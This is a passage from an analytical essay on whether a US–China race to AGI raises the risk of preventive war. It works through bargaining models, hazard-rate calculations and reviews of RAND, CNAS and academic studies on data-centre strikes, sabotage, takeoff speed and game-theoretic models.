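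Powell also describes how war can be rational without a shift in power. If each side gets half the stake but has to spend 0.3 a year to deter the other, peace is worth (0.5 − 0.3) × 20 = 4, while a war that removes the threat for good is worth 5. An AI race that forced both governments to spend heavily for decades could lead to this kind of war even if neither gained an advantage.

Thomas Chadefaux, another political scientist, objects that states can bargain over the shift itself. In the first example, a rising state that slowed its gains from 5 points a year to 3 would raise the value of peace to 5.18, just above the value of war. The rising state would lose some future power but avoid a war that would harm it too. An American government could, in principle, make the same trade by limiting its largest AI training runs.

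A concession over AI may itself change which state is stronger. If the United States slows down and China secretly doesn't, the United States becomes the declining state. In Powell's example of Czechoslovakia, too, giving up something that affects future power makes the other side stronger and leads to further demands. But a promise to develop AI slowly has one advantage over a promise to behave well after winning the race, because a rival that notices the leader breaking it can still respond. The value of a bargain over speed therefore depends on inspection, which is difficult for the reasons Kreps describes.

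Philipp Fuerst argues in a doctoral dissertation that scholars generally overrate the danger of power shifts, because a rising state has strong incentives to reassure its rival. In his game-theoretic model, reassurance is common and usually prevents an attack. This makes sense for a state that expects to grow for decades and wants to avoid being attacked in the meantime. It is less clear how well reassurance works when the rising state could gain a lead that nobody can ever reverse.

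### How sure a government has to be

Much of the fear about AGI depends on a decisive strategic advantage that may never exist. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a state would need to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to something less than disastrous, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Fearon expresses a similar doubt about disarming a nuclear power in his more recent essay on AGI.

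A government may act on the fear of such an advantage without being certain that its rival will gain it. In the earlier example, the declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now. If its rival gains a decisive advantage next year, which happens with probability π, the declining state gets nothing from then on. Otherwise the balance stays as it is. If war now is worth W, peace is worth 1 + 0.95 × (1 − π) × W. The table shows how likely the decisive advantage has to be before war is the better choice.

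| Cost of war | Value of war now | Chance of a decisive advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | More than 8% |
| 5 | 5 | More than 16% |
| 7 | 3 | More than 30% |
| 8 | 2 | More than 47% |
| 9 or more | 1 or less | War is never better |

At a cost of 5, a government that thinks its rival will probably fail to gain a decisive advantage might still attack. But the calculation assumes that this year is its last chance to attack. If the government expected to know more in a year and still be able to attack then, it would have good reason to wait.

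Leaders may give the idea much less than a 16% chance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this is one of the best reasons to doubt that preventive war will happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency makes them less likely to start a preventive war, but it would also leave them badly prepared for AI that escapes human control.

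Rendall and colleagues cite a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a Manhattan Project-scale programme to acquire AGI, and President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. But they think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Official enthusiasm for AI is also weaker evidence than it looks that leaders expect the loser of the race to be helpless, since a politician can call AI the key to the future because he wants fewer regulations or more investment.

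Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this creates a dilemma for supporters of a race. The usual case for the United States racing to build superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to stop the United States by force. Anyone who thinks China would accept defeat has to give up one of the assumptions, and with it much of the reason for racing.

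We can mostly only guess how officials would act on such beliefs, though exercises give a hint. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting benefit to whoever got it first recommended more aggressive action, which would have required cutting short the government's normal procedures. Mistakes in an exercise have no real consequences, so the result is better evidence of the direction in which such beliefs push officials than of how far officials would go.

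RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards AGI") suggests that uncertainty about what AGI can do might make pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't see clearly. In the table, uncertainty could raise a sceptical leader's π from 2% to 20%, or lower an alarmed leader's from 60% to 20%.

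### Promises of restraint

The leading state could try to convince its rival that it would leave the rival alone even if it had a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint", and they call using the advantage to threaten another country's survival "trampling".

They identify two difficulties. First, the United States would be making promises now about a future in which it would be far more powerful. Its conduct today, while other countries can still resist it, is poor evidence of how it would behave when they couldn't. The penalties for breaking a promise might also seem trivial compared with what it could gain. Second, governments change. A sincere president can't guarantee what her successor will do, or even what she herself will want once domination is within reach.

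States often commit themselves by making public promises, because breaking them damages a leader's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that such promises would be enough here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States appeared to benefit. Other countries normally punish a dishonest state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but that threat means little to a state that no longer needs them.

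They put more hope in "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. A rival can sometimes test these technical limits, which is an improvement over promises it can't test. However, some of their mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. There is also an obvious tension in asking a state to spend billions on an overwhelming advantage and then disable it in a way its enemies can check.

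Partial reassurance might be enough, though. In the table's example with a war cost of 5, Beijing's choice depends on the chance that Washington both gains a decisive advantage and uses it for trampling. If Beijing is certain that Washington will gain the advantage, it prefers peace only if it believes the chance of trampling is below 16%. If it puts the chance of the advantage at only 30%, it can prefer peace even while thinking that Washington would be slightly more likely than not to trample it if it did gain the advantage. Patell and Guest similarly argue, without numbers, that restraint is very hard when everyone expects American dominance and becomes more feasible as doubts about it grow. A rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs even less reassurance, because the promise of restraint only has to hold until then.

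### Nuclear retaliation

The last row of the table shows the strongest objection to the whole argument. Half of a stake worth 20 is worth 10, so if war costs more than 10, fighting is worse than giving up the entire stake forever. The incentive to fight already disappears at a cost of 9, however fast power shifts, because a state at peace can collect this year's benefit before it loses everything. A nuclear exchange would surely cost the United States or China more than either could win by it.

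Rendall and colleagues agree that it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. Training a better model kills no one, so a government that wanted to attack would have to explain to its own generals and allies why a data center justified the risk of losing several cities.

They also think that a government might take that risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. The Cuban case supports only part of this. President Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war, but he chose a blockade over the air strikes that some advisers wanted. He was also responding to missiles that American spy planes had photographed.

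The nuclear objection has a more basic weakness, which is that the model gives defeat without a fight a value of zero. A government that expects its rival to destroy it would put the value far lower. If such a defeat is worth −10 and looks certain, peace is worth at most 1 − 0.95 × 10 = −8.5. A war that costs 15 is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so war is the better choice. Nuclear deterrence therefore depends on each side believing that it could survive losing the race. This is one reason restraint might matter even between states that can already destroy each other.

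An attacker might also hope to avoid a nuclear response. If a nuclear war would be a loss of 100 and a limited attack has a 5% chance of leading to one, the expected loss from escalation is 5, which is low enough to make some preventive attacks look worthwhile. The decision then depends on how well leaders can estimate that 5%, and they have little relevant precedent. Since 2024, Ukraine has repeatedly struck Russian oil refineries and arms plants, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Russia, whereas a strike on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers.

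### Attacks on data centres

Most people who discuss AGI and preventive war have a limited attack in mind. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that countries will launch cyberattacks on data centres, or even physically attack computing and energy infrastructure, to stop rivals racing to superintelligence. Patell and Guest place these three at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is.

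At the low end they place the work of Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that, in their view, govern the decision:

- the nature of the expected shift in power;
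- how well different kinds of preventive action would work;
- what those actions would cost;
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including the rival making extreme demands once it is stronger.

A rough calculation shows when attacking a rival might be rational. Suppose a government would lose 8 units if its rival gained AGI and exploited it. The government thinks there is a 50% chance that this will happen and a 50% chance that an attack would prevent it. The expected gain from attacking is 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2 units. If the government would lose 100 units in a nuclear war, a 2% chance of causing one would cancel that gain. If the government becomes certain that its rival will exploit AGI, the expected gain doubles to 4 units. If the rival then spreads its computers over many well-protected sites, cutting the attack's chance of success to 25%, the gain falls back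 to 2.

Burdette and Demelash recommend this kind of dispersal and protection if AGI turns out to depend on a few enormous data centres. It should help once finished, but a rival might see a reason to attack before the best targets disappear.

Clark asks in a heading whether the race will make war more likely, and answers "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This fits the paper's finding that the odds are highest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. The heading leaves out that the paper still considers war unlikely. The risk could be several times higher under those beliefs and still be small. The paper gives no figure for the risk with or without them, so a forecaster can't use it to decide whether to add 5 percentage points or half a point to the annual hazard rate.

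A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive "attacks" in a conclusion where the first version had "preventive war". The difference matters for forecasts because sabotage could be likely even if war is not. A cyberattack that ruins a training run and kills nobody is a preventive attack, but it would fall far below the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in Clare's definition of a great-power war.

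Some American analysts now openly discuss physical strikes. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes on how AGI could change competition between the United States and China. Stokes writes that if a surprise breakthrough brought China, now months behind, close to AGI or let it get there first, the US government should consider extreme measures. These include military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China has AGI.

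News coverage made this sound more urgent. The blog *Quick Luddite Notes* reproduces a South China Morning Post story with the headline "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". According to the story, Stokes told an online event that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such action, which sites to hit and with what weapons, while weighing the risk of a general war. He was recommending that the government prepare for a Chinese breakthrough that may not happen, and consider strikes only if it does. His advice is evidence that people close to government take the idea seriously, but it is not a forecast of war, though planners in Beijing may see it as more threatening.

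Some of the strikes Stokes discusses would aim to stop a rival from getting AGI first. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is relatively more likely from a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one. The preventive-war inequality gives one possible reason. With war costs of 5, a state with a 50% chance of winning attacks only if that chance will fall by at least about 4 points in a year. For a state with a 90% chance, a fall of about 2 points is enough, because it could already win nearly everything by force and its rival has little left to offer. A state with AGI might also have better cyberweapons and missile defences, and so fear retaliation less.

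A country with a monopoly on AGI might attack to protect it as a second country approached AGI, possibly years after the transition window closed. A forecaster who accepts this view should move part of the extra hazard in the three-rate model to those later years.

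## Whether a faster takeoff makes war more or less likely

A faster takeoff gives a rival less time to attack, but it may also make the rival more likely to attack in any given month. Whether a faster takeoff raises the overall risk of war depends on which effect is larger.

In the three-rate model, the transition window adds w × L to the cumulative hazard, where w is the added yearly hazard and L is the window's length in years. Most people who disagree about how takeoff speed affects the risk of war accept that a faster takeoff shortens L, but they differ on how much it raises w.

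### Three assumptions about speed

In the earlier example, a three-year window with 5 added points a year gave a 13.9% chance of war from the added hazard alone. To estimate the chance for a six-month or ten-year window, a forecaster has to assume how the added yearly hazard changes with takeoff speed. It might stay at 5 points at any speed. It might rise in proportion to speed, so that the total over the window stays the same. Or it might rise with the square of speed, so that a takeoff twice as fast is four times as dangerous per month.

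| Length of window | Same yearly hazard at any speed | Same total hazard at any speed | Yearly hazard rises with speed squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5% | 13.9% | 59.3% |
| 3 years | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 10 years | 39.3% | 13.9% | 4.4% |

The 59.3% figure assumes a takeoff that fits three years of progress into six months. That is six times as fast, so the yearly hazard is 36 times as high, or 180%. It can exceed 100% because it is a rate rather than a probability. Half a year at 180% adds 0.9 to the cumulative hazard, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59.3%. In the ten-year window, the yearly hazard is 0.45%.

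These numbers are illustrative, and the columns agree at three years only because the example starts there. If the yearly hazard is the same at every speed, the chance of war over 20 years, including the baseline risk of 1% a year, ranges from 20.1% for the six-month window to 50.3% for the ten-year one. If the hazard rises with the square of speed, the order reverses, with 66.7% for the six-month window and 21.7% for the ten-year one. Even an accurate estimate for a three-year takeoff therefore can't show whether a faster one would be safer.

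The general rule is simple. Suppose AI has to cover a distance D between roughly human level and far beyond it, at speed v, so the window lasts D / v years. If the added yearly hazard is k × vⁿ, where k is a constant, the total is

k × vⁿ × D / v = k × D × vⁿ⁻¹.

A faster takeoff raises the total risk of war only if n is greater than 1, meaning that doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly hazard. This is a much stronger claim than saying that fast progress makes each year more dangerous.

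In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, the risk of catastrophe can likewise depend on both the level of technology and how fast it advances, and n describes how strongly the risk depends on speed. Of the two cases described earlier, n is 0 if the danger comes from time spent at a risky level of technology, and 1 if each experiment carries a fixed risk. If haste also made people careless with each experiment, n would be above 1 and acceleration would increase the overall risk.

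The gap between the two sides' technology matters more for war than the level of that technology. Delaney points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China wouldn't automatically make the United States supreme. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably keep its power. Two countries that advance quickly at the same pace could therefore be safer than two that advance slowly while one pulls ahead.

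But speed can also widen the gap between the leader and its rivals. A six-month head start covers a twentieth of a ten-year takeoff but all of a six-month one. This is one possible reason the hazard of war would rise with the square of speed. If AI advances twice as fast, there may be twice as many alarming breakthroughs a year, and each may be twice as likely to start a war because the lead at stake is twice as large. The rule must fail at extreme speeds because no breakthrough can be more than 100% likely to start a war, and a week-long takeoff may end before anyone can start one.

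### Why speed might be dangerous

States keep the peace today partly because they expect to go on dealing with each other. A government that launches a nuclear attack can expect one in return, and one that breaks a trade agreement can expect sanctions. Rapid technological change weakens this restraint because a state that gets far enough ahead may no longer fear retaliation. That prospect gives its rivals a motive for preventive war.

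Faster change also gives governments more secrets to keep, and makes each one more valuable, which worsens the problem of hidden information.

Leaders would also have to make decisions about weapons they barely understand, with very little sleep and no similar crises to learn from. Most would hate the idea of starting a nuclear war, but a leader who wrongly thinks her country is about to lose everything might do it anyway. People frightened by rapid change may also care more about their country's standing, which would make it harder for a government to give up some sovereignty in a deal.

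AI could reduce some of these dangers by helping governments negotiate, check that others are keeping agreements, or predict the results of an attack. But officials need time to learn which tools they can trust. If the new weapons arrive before then, there will be a dangerous period when governments have the weapons but don't yet know which tools to trust.

Diplomacy also takes time. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage notes that governments set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. That was 17 years after the first use of the bomb. A three-year takeoff would leave governments no time to learn this way. Brundage adds that existing hotlines may be too slow if automated systems start a fight, and that there is little public sign that governments are preparing for that.

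There is also some support for the view that leaders who expect a fast takeoff are more dangerous. In the passage that Clark quotes, the RAND researchers think belief in powerful AI is especially dangerous if leaders "also expect rapid changes" and lasting benefits from being first. But this is a judgement about how leaders would reason given the speed they expect, and the actual speed may be very different.

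All these arguments are reasons to think that a faster takeoff is more dangerous per month, but not necessarily in total. A six-month takeoff has to be more than six times as dangerous per month as a three-year one to carry more risk overall. If it were only twice as dangerous per month, it would add 4.9% to the chance of war, compared with 13.9% for the three-year takeoff. I would not be surprised by a factor of ten in a real crisis, but nobody has given a good reason to prefer ten to two.

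A slow takeoff could also add to the ambiguity that worries Kreps. She describes a slow path with many secret, unregulated "almost-AGIs", each of which could fail in unexpected ways.

### Too fast to stop

Some people argue instead that a very fast takeoff would make war less likely. If AI improves itself so quickly that one country gains an unbeatable lead in weeks, they argue, its rivals will have no time to organise an attack and no hope of winning a war afterwards. The rivals might try to cut their computer networks off from the outside world, but that would not protect them from much better conventional weapons.

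A rival could attack before the takeoff begins, as soon as it can see a decisive lead coming. If governments fear a three-month takeoff for five years before it starts, the window for attack includes those five years. Suppose the fear adds 1 percentage point a year to the hazard of war during that time, and the takeoff itself adds 5 points a year for three months. The added chance of war is then 4.9% over the five years of waiting and only 1.2% during the takeoff, so an estimate that covered only the takeoff would miss most of the added risk.

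But uncertainty about the date weakens this reply. In the earlier example of a war that costs 5, a declining state attacks only if it sees more than a 16% chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage in the next year. Suppose it sees a 10% chance each year of a sudden takeoff that would be too fast to stop. It then puts the chance of a takeoff within a decade at about 65%, but because the chance in any single year is below 16%, waiting is the better choice each year until the takeoff comes and it is too late to attack.

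This is the best argument that a sudden takeoff would be peaceful, but it depends on the takeoff arriving without much warning. If intelligence reports raised the rival's estimate of the chance of a takeoff in the coming year from 10% to 30%, the rival would have a reason to attack at once.

In a fast takeoff, the leader would also know far more than anyone else about what its AI can do. A rival might attack in the mistaken belief that it could still win. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, and a leader that fears attack has a strong reason to keep its work secret.

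An unbeatable lead also does not guarantee that the leader will be peaceful. A country that can disarm China or Russia might demand that its rival give up its weapons, and the Chinese or Russian government might fight even if it expected to lose. A short, one-sided war with 1,000 battle deaths would still count as a great-power war under Clare's definition. In the three-rate model, this danger belongs mostly in the hazard after the window, so a forecaster who considers only whether rivals can stop the takeoff leaves it out.

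### A dangerous middle

The risk might instead be highest at some intermediate speed. Delaney makes this case while discussing "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that countries will sabotage any rival that races for superintelligence. If takeoff is too fast, it may take China by surprise, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. A takeoff that lasts months or years probably gives China both a reason to act and the time to do so.

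Delaney suggests that a slow takeoff could remove this reason for war because China might trust itself to catch up quickly, either by developing similar systems or by stealing American ones. If it could still steal the best models late in the takeoff, the United States might never have much of a lead. The main difficulty, he says, is that China has fewer advanced chips and might be unable to compete even with the same models.

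A small change to the earlier calculation produces this pattern. Suppose a rival needs six months to notice what is happening, agree on a response and prepare it, so only the rest of the window is dangerous. Suppose also that the yearly hazard rises with the square of takeoff speed and is still 5 percentage points a year for a three-year window.

| Length of window | Time left to attack | Added yearly hazard | Added chance of war |
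|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 180% | 0% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 45% | 20.1% |
| 3 years | 2.5 years | 5% | 11.8% |
| 10 years | 9.5 years | 0.45% | 4.2% |

With these assumptions, the risk is highest when the window lasts twice as long as the rival takes to react. If the rival needs six months, the riskiest window is one year. If a more cautious or less observant government needs two years, the riskiest window is four years, though the added chance of war would be only 5.5%.

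The peak disappears if the yearly hazard is the same at every speed. The six-month window still adds nothing, but the ten-year window now adds 37.8%, more than any shorter window. A very fast takeoff might be safe because it leaves too little time to react. A forecaster who thinks a slow takeoff would also be safe needs a separate reason, such as China's ability to catch up.

The weakest part of Delaney's case is the assumption that China will notice in time. He expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, and he thinks American companies are unlikely to have good enough security to prevent it. But he also reports that influential people in China appear more doubtful than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could have years to react and still do nothing. Its leaders could also receive accurate intelligence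 about an American system but fail to see what it would make possible. A government's reaction time therefore depends on what it believes as well as how fast it can act, and outsiders are unlikely to know that time to within a factor of two.

Delaney also gives about a 25% chance that three things all happen. He puts the chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence at about 70%. If China expects this, he gives about a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. The 25% is the product of these estimates. Because it covers only the case where the United States backs down, it is not an estimate of the chance of war.

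That 25% is the chance that a campaign of sabotage succeeds and the United States gives way. The campaign could consist entirely of cyberattacks and cut cables. The danger of war is greater in the cases the figure leaves out, where China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. On his numbers, these have a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. They might not lead to war, because the United States could move its computers underground and carry on. If half of them did (an invented share), the chance of war from this route would be about 8%.

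Delaney doesn't specify a takeoff speed for any of his three probabilities. A forecaster who accepts his reasoning should lower the first one if takeoff lasts a few weeks, because China might not notice it, or several decades, because China might not expect to lose. His 25% is therefore a rough average over the speeds he thinks plausible, and it could be quite wrong for any one of them.

### Progress that rivals can see

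Two takeoffs of the same length can differ in how much outsiders see. One might involve steady improvements that every government can track, while the other happens inside a single secret laboratory.

One argument is that a visible takeoff is more likely to cause war than a hidden one. If progress is predictable, or if rivals can see what is happening in the leader's laboratories, they will eventually realise that automated AI research keeps widening the gap and that waiting makes their position worse. They will then attack the leader's AI programme while they still can, and the attack will grow into a very destructive war.

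This argument depends on the large assumptions that access to AI almost alone decides which country is more powerful, and that governments fail to reach any agreement on dangerous AI. It also moves quickly from an attack on a research programme to a war between superpowers, although a rival may prefer a cyberattack to a missile.

Kreps instead hopes that visibility would calm rivals. Both views can be right, because the effect of visibility depends on what the rival would have believed without it.

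Letting a rival see the leader's progress can raise or lower the chance of war, depending on whether the rival's estimate of the danger starts below or above the threshold at which it would attack. In the example with a 16% threshold, suppose a rival that can't see the leader's progress puts the chance of a decisive advantage next year at 10%. That is below the threshold, so it doesn't attack. If it could see everything, it would learn whether the advantage was coming and attack in the 10% of cases where it was, so transparency would raise the chance of war from zero to 10%. If the rival's estimate started at 20% instead, it would be certain to attack without this information, and transparency would lower the chance of war to 20%.

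Most governments currently seem complacent. If so, more visibility into AI progress could raise the risk of war in the short run, though it would also let governments notice a problem early enough to negotiate. The same inspections that reveal a growing lead could show that the leader was keeping a promise to slow down. This possibility is missing from the argument for a preventive strike only because one of the argument's premises is that there is no agreement to check.

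Visibility can also affect what kind of attack a rival chooses. Delaney lists one option for people who want mutual sabotage to work as a deterrent, which is to give AI projects less than the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more and do more damage through cyberattacks, so they would have less need for missiles. This might make great-power war less likely but attacks more common. It would also make dangerous models easier for criminals and terrorists to steal, which is a serious drawback.

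### No obvious moment to attack

Mazarr, a RAND researcher, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there will be an obvious moment for a rival to stop the leader by force. He had already criticised the idea of mutual sabotage in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary responding to the strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed.

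Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, over a longer period than some of its advocates suggest. He also expects it to arrive unevenly, so AI might become superhuman at writing software while still making ordinary mistakes in military planning. Even where AI is very good, he thinks its advantages will take time to have any effect, because scientists have to test discoveries and factories have to make products. If he is right, one country won't suddenly become unbeatable and leave its rival to choose between attacking and surrendering.

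He also thinks that intelligence about the other side's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. Nuclear deterrence is clearer because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Delaney describes how a leader could exploit the uncertainty by adding computing power a little at a time, so that no single addition seemed worth fighting over.

Delaney has two replies to this. The first is that deterrence can work without a precise line. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do over a NATO country to get shot down, yet it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. The second is that a rival can show where its limits are by starting small. A government that begins with cyberattacks gives its opponent time to negotiate before anyone launches a missile.

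Both replies show how threats might restrain the leader, but they don't quite show that war is likely. The more serious problem for Mazarr is that uncertainty about the threshold could cause a war as well as prevent one. He makes this point himself when he criticizes the idea of mutual sabotage. He argues that if each side threatened to strike when the other got too close, and neither knew what "too close" meant, they would watch each other with near paranoia and could easily make a mistake. He avoids this danger in his own account by expecting governments not to make such threats, but a government can fear a rival without having announced a policy.

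A gradual transition could also replace one large threshold with many small ones. Suppose there are 20 alarming advances over a decade, in areas such as submarine detection, missile defence and cyberweapons, and each has a 0.5% chance of provoking a war. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. Spreading the shift in power over many steps makes war less likely only if the combined risk from those steps is lower than the risk from a single large one.

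Mazarr's best evidence is about what people believe now. He reports that American officials and AI leaders expect to stay ahead, and that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a long competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Governments with these beliefs have little reason to start a preventive war. He accepts that a single dramatic advance could change their minds, and that leaders could act because they believed one was coming, even if it wasn't.

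Mazarr is more confident because of practical obstacles. He and his colleagues argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If that is true, a rival would have to choose between a limited attack, which might achieve little, and nuclear war. The case for a limited attack is stronger while computing power remains concentrated. Delaney thinks AI computing is currently centralised enough to be fairly easy to sabotage or destroy.

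Instead of making threats, Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, closely monitor each other's progress, and spread out and protect their data centres. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other so little. The plan also needs the gradual transition he predicts, because protected sites take years to build. If AI suddenly accelerated when a country was halfway through the work, it would have few of the benefits.

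### What formal games can show

Game theory can show what a government has an incentive to do, but it doesn't give a probability of war unless the modeller builds one in. The modeller specifies the players, their choices and their payoffs, then usually looks for an equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing its choice alone.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, present a game of this kind with two identical countries. Each chooses either a baseline approach to AGI or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same approach, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If at least one country accelerates, both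 lose c when AGI arrives.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain is greater than the cost c, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, so the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 66, compared with 60 if both hold back. But both countries have the same incentive, so both accelerate and each expects only 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player acts in its own interest and both end up worse off.

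If the cost is 20, a country that accelerates alone expects only 56, so it has no reason to accelerate while its rival holds back. Cooperation is then stable, but so is a race, because a country that held back while its rival accelerated would expect 24, compared with 40 if it joined in. Each country therefore needs to be confident about what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways of checking.

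The cost c covers the misuse of AI, loss of control over it and instability between great powers. War is therefore one of several risks combined in a number the modeller chooses, and the model doesn't estimate how likely war is. A cost of 10 could represent a small chance of nuclear war, a larger chance of an AI-designed pandemic or some combination of the two. The cost also comes too late to represent a preventive war, because countries incur c only when AGI arrives, and a state that wants to stop its rival from getting AGI has to attack before then.

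Abraham and colleagues also have a version in which the countries play round after round until one of them develops AGI. They get smaller rewards along the way, such as profits from ordinary AI. Let r be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If each country sticks to one approach throughout, cooperation is stable when the reward per round from holding back exceeds the reward from accelerating alone by more than

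r / (1 − r) × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c].

With the numbers above and a cost of 10, the expression in brackets is 6. Holding back then has to yield only 0.67 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but 6 more if the chance is 50%. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets closer because there are fewer ordinary profits to lose and the final prize is more immediate. A forecaster could take this as a reason to expect a fiercer race under short timelines.

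The model is much less useful for judging how takeoff speed affects the risk of war. Acceleration doesn't change the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, so it affects who is likely to win but not when. The game also ends as soon as AGI arrives, so it doesn't include a takeoff. The result isn't evidence that faster AI makes war more likely, because the model assumes that acceleration brings a shared risk and predicts whether governments will accelerate anyway.

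Abraham and colleagues acknowledge many of the game's simplifications. The second country might benefit so much from copying the first that racing makes no sense. Haste might cause small accidents, and public anger about them might slow the country that was trying to go faster. Real governments also know things about their own programmes that their rivals don't, whereas both players in the game have the same information. Including these possibilities could alter the equilibrium, and some of them seem at least as realistic as the original assumptions.

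*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to modeling war because it lets the United States and China sabotage each other. In the simplest game, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. When he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that doesn't do what its makers intended, cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible.

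Root's inputs are the choices open to each country and their payoffs, and his outputs are the strategies the countries would probably choose. A result in which both sides prefer sabotage shows only that they have an incentive to sabotage each other. Two countries with that incentive could quietly disrupt each other's training runs for years without any battle deaths.

Repeated play can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, because a country that cheats today can expect punishment later, but it makes competition worse in Root's. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the players have different options, and slowing one's own programme is a very different choice from damaging someone else's. A result about stability can therefore depend heavily on which moves the modeller allows.

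To get a probability of war from either game, a forecaster would have to add her own estimates. She might put the chance that both countries accelerate at 70%, and the chance of war at 25% if they do and 10% if both hold back. Her overall probability of war would then be 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 10% = 20.5%. The games can help her estimate the chance that both accelerate, but not the two chances of war, which matter just as much.

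### Exercises with people

Simulations with human players can include confusion, mistrust and bad advice, which a simple game usually leaves out. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, each group faces a scenario that is both an immediate crisis for the United States and a sign of where AI may be heading. Someone playing the National Security Adviser leads the discussion.

Participants in the exercise are given a scenario, including how far AI has advanced, and make recommendations. If a group recommends sabotage, that shows informed people can find the option reasonable in one imagined situation, but not how often a president would agree or how China would respond.

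Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, lets players explore a longer scenario. Its games often include international agreements and problems making them last. Cybersecurity has proved critical, and unexpected crises can completely change the direction of AI development. These results are useful warnings for a forecaster who has imagined only one smooth path to AGI, but they partly reflect the game's rules and the people who choose to play it.

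The number of wars in such games isn't a reliable guide to the probability of a real war, because players lose nothing by starting one, but comparing groups of players could be more informative. Organisers could give randomly chosen groups the same crisis, telling half of them that their rival will have a decisive lead in six months and the other half that it will take three years. Comparing how often each half attacks would give some evidence about how speed changes people's decisions, even if both halves attacked far more often than real leaders would.

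## What attacks on nuclear programmes show about timing

In the three-rate model, the hazard of war rises when a rival can see a decisive lead coming and changes again once an attack can no longer prevent it. Nobody has seen this happen with AGI, but governments have watched their rivals work towards nuclear weapons and have sometimes bombed their facilities. The political scientist Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without the bomb, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. If the parallel with AGI holds, such attacks should become more likely as a programme nears success and much less likely afterwards.

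### Attacking before the weapon is ready

The earlier test for preventive war assumed that both sides know when power will shift, but nobody knows exactly when a weapons programme will succeed. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, therefore give the rival a chance λ of getting the weapon in any given year. The other state already has it. Until the programme succeeds, the rival can offer everything the two sides are disputing, but it can't bind itself to be so generous afterwards. The armed state does better by attacking now when

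[δ / (1 − δ)] × λ × (d − c) > 1 − r.

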